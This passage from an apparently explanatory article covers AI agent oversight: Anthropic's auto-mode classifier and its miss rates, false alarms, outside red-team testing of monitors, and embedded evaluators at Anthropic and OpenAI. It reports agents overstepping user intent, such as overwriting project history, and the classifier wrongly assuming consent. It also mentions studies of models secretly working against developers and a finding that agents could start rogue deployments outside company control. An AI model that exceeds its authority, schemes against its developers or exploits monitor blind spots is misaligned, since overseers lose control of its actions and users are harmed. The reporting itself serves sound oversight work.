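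Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode and may keep manual approval for riskier work, and because an AI model rated the harm. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since auto mode lets its agents run longer.

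### What the monitor misses

The classifier did worse on actions that agents had really attempted. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier allowed about nine of them (17 per cent). With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. The agent may have read the request in the same generous way. When one company builds both models, probably from similar training data, they are likely to share some misunderstandings, which would make the classifier's check less useful than its overall catch rate suggests. The experiment with the testers couldn't measure this, because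 the dangerous commands were planted rather than chosen by an agent.

Anthropic says that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who really does check every action carefully.

The 17 per cent may also be too low. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any that nobody noticed. Users see what the classifier blocks, but an action it wrongly allows looks the same as a harmless one. A user who watches it block several bad commands may trust it more without learning anything about the ones it missed.

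False alarms become a problem when a monitor alerts a person every time it flags an action. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a monitor with these error rates checks 10,000 actions. It flags about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so five alerts in six are false. Staff might get used to dismissing alerts, as Enbridge's did. Anthropic avoids most of these alerts by returning blocked actions to the agent, but people then learn less about what the agent was trying to do.

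Monitors also need to be checked. One employee each from METR, the nonprofit whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with planted attacks, then tested it again after Anthropic had strengthened it. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret, so Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to them. The attacks were much more malicious than ordinary traffic, however, so the miss rate is a poor guide to everyday use.

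### The promise of evaluators inside the companies

When a company alone builds a monitor, tests it and responds to its findings, outsiders have little basis for judging it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes working with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

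Amodei said the evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". Three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not approve the whole text.

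An evaluator's independence also depends on its financial ties to the company it assesses. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

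### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety evidence, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators are meant to see that evidence and report on it. METR got the widest access.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have more limited arrangements. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing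 one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's permission to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how these terms can work in practice. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, although three weeks earlier it had described a narrower right to redact. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and say which conclusions depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

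Members of the public are therefore reviewers who see only outputs. They learn what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but can't follow the reasoning from the evidence. METR's own understanding was limited too, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.

Six people also can't see everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says he expects a team that reads as much as an employee receives, while also designing its own tests, to spend most of its time keeping up. The Hugging Face investigators had the same difficulty with a much narrower task.

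### OpenAI's four pilots

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI announced with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will review the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training.

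Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI are tighter than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with access limited to the agreed questions. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Apollo may publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

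In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilots fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

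Access to messages would matter because they may contain the only record of discussions like those in the Hugging Face case, where staff saw early warnings and decided not to act on them.

More access also won't settle what evaluators should conclude. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, so auditors have little to verify yet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to extend beyond the settings where researchers tested the model.

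### Who can stop the work

| Arrangement | What the person in charge sees | Who can stop the work | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | One proposed action at a time | The user, before each action | Testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands |
| Developer's review at the end | The finished change and test results, and the trace if they open it | The developer, who can refuse the change | Interviews; in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers fixed 39% of silent defects |
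| Auto mode | What the classifier blocked, and the output | The classifier, for single actions; the user, at any time | It blocked 89% of planted commands and about 83% of 52 real ones |
| OpenAI's internal monitor | Alerts about suspicious runs | Staff, or an automatic pause after 30 minutes | Outside testers found new weaknesses |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems and staff, with some exclusions | Anthropic | One assessment, with most of the key evidence redacted |
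| OpenAI's pilots | Selected models, data and staff | OpenAI | Reports still to come |

The two companies have announced that evaluators may look, ask questions and publish. Neither has announced that an evaluator may pause a training run or hold back a release. The NRC, by contrast, can order a reactor to shut down based on what its resident inspectors find.

Evaluators can still influence decisions by publishing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reported that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small, not very robust rogue deployments, meaning agents running outside the company's control. A warning like that can persuade a company to tighten its controls, but it arrives weeks or months after the work it describes, and the company decides how to respond.

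Some of these arrangements will soon become mandatory. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to giving qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). From January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire their own independent auditors to check their compliance, and to publish summaries of the audits.
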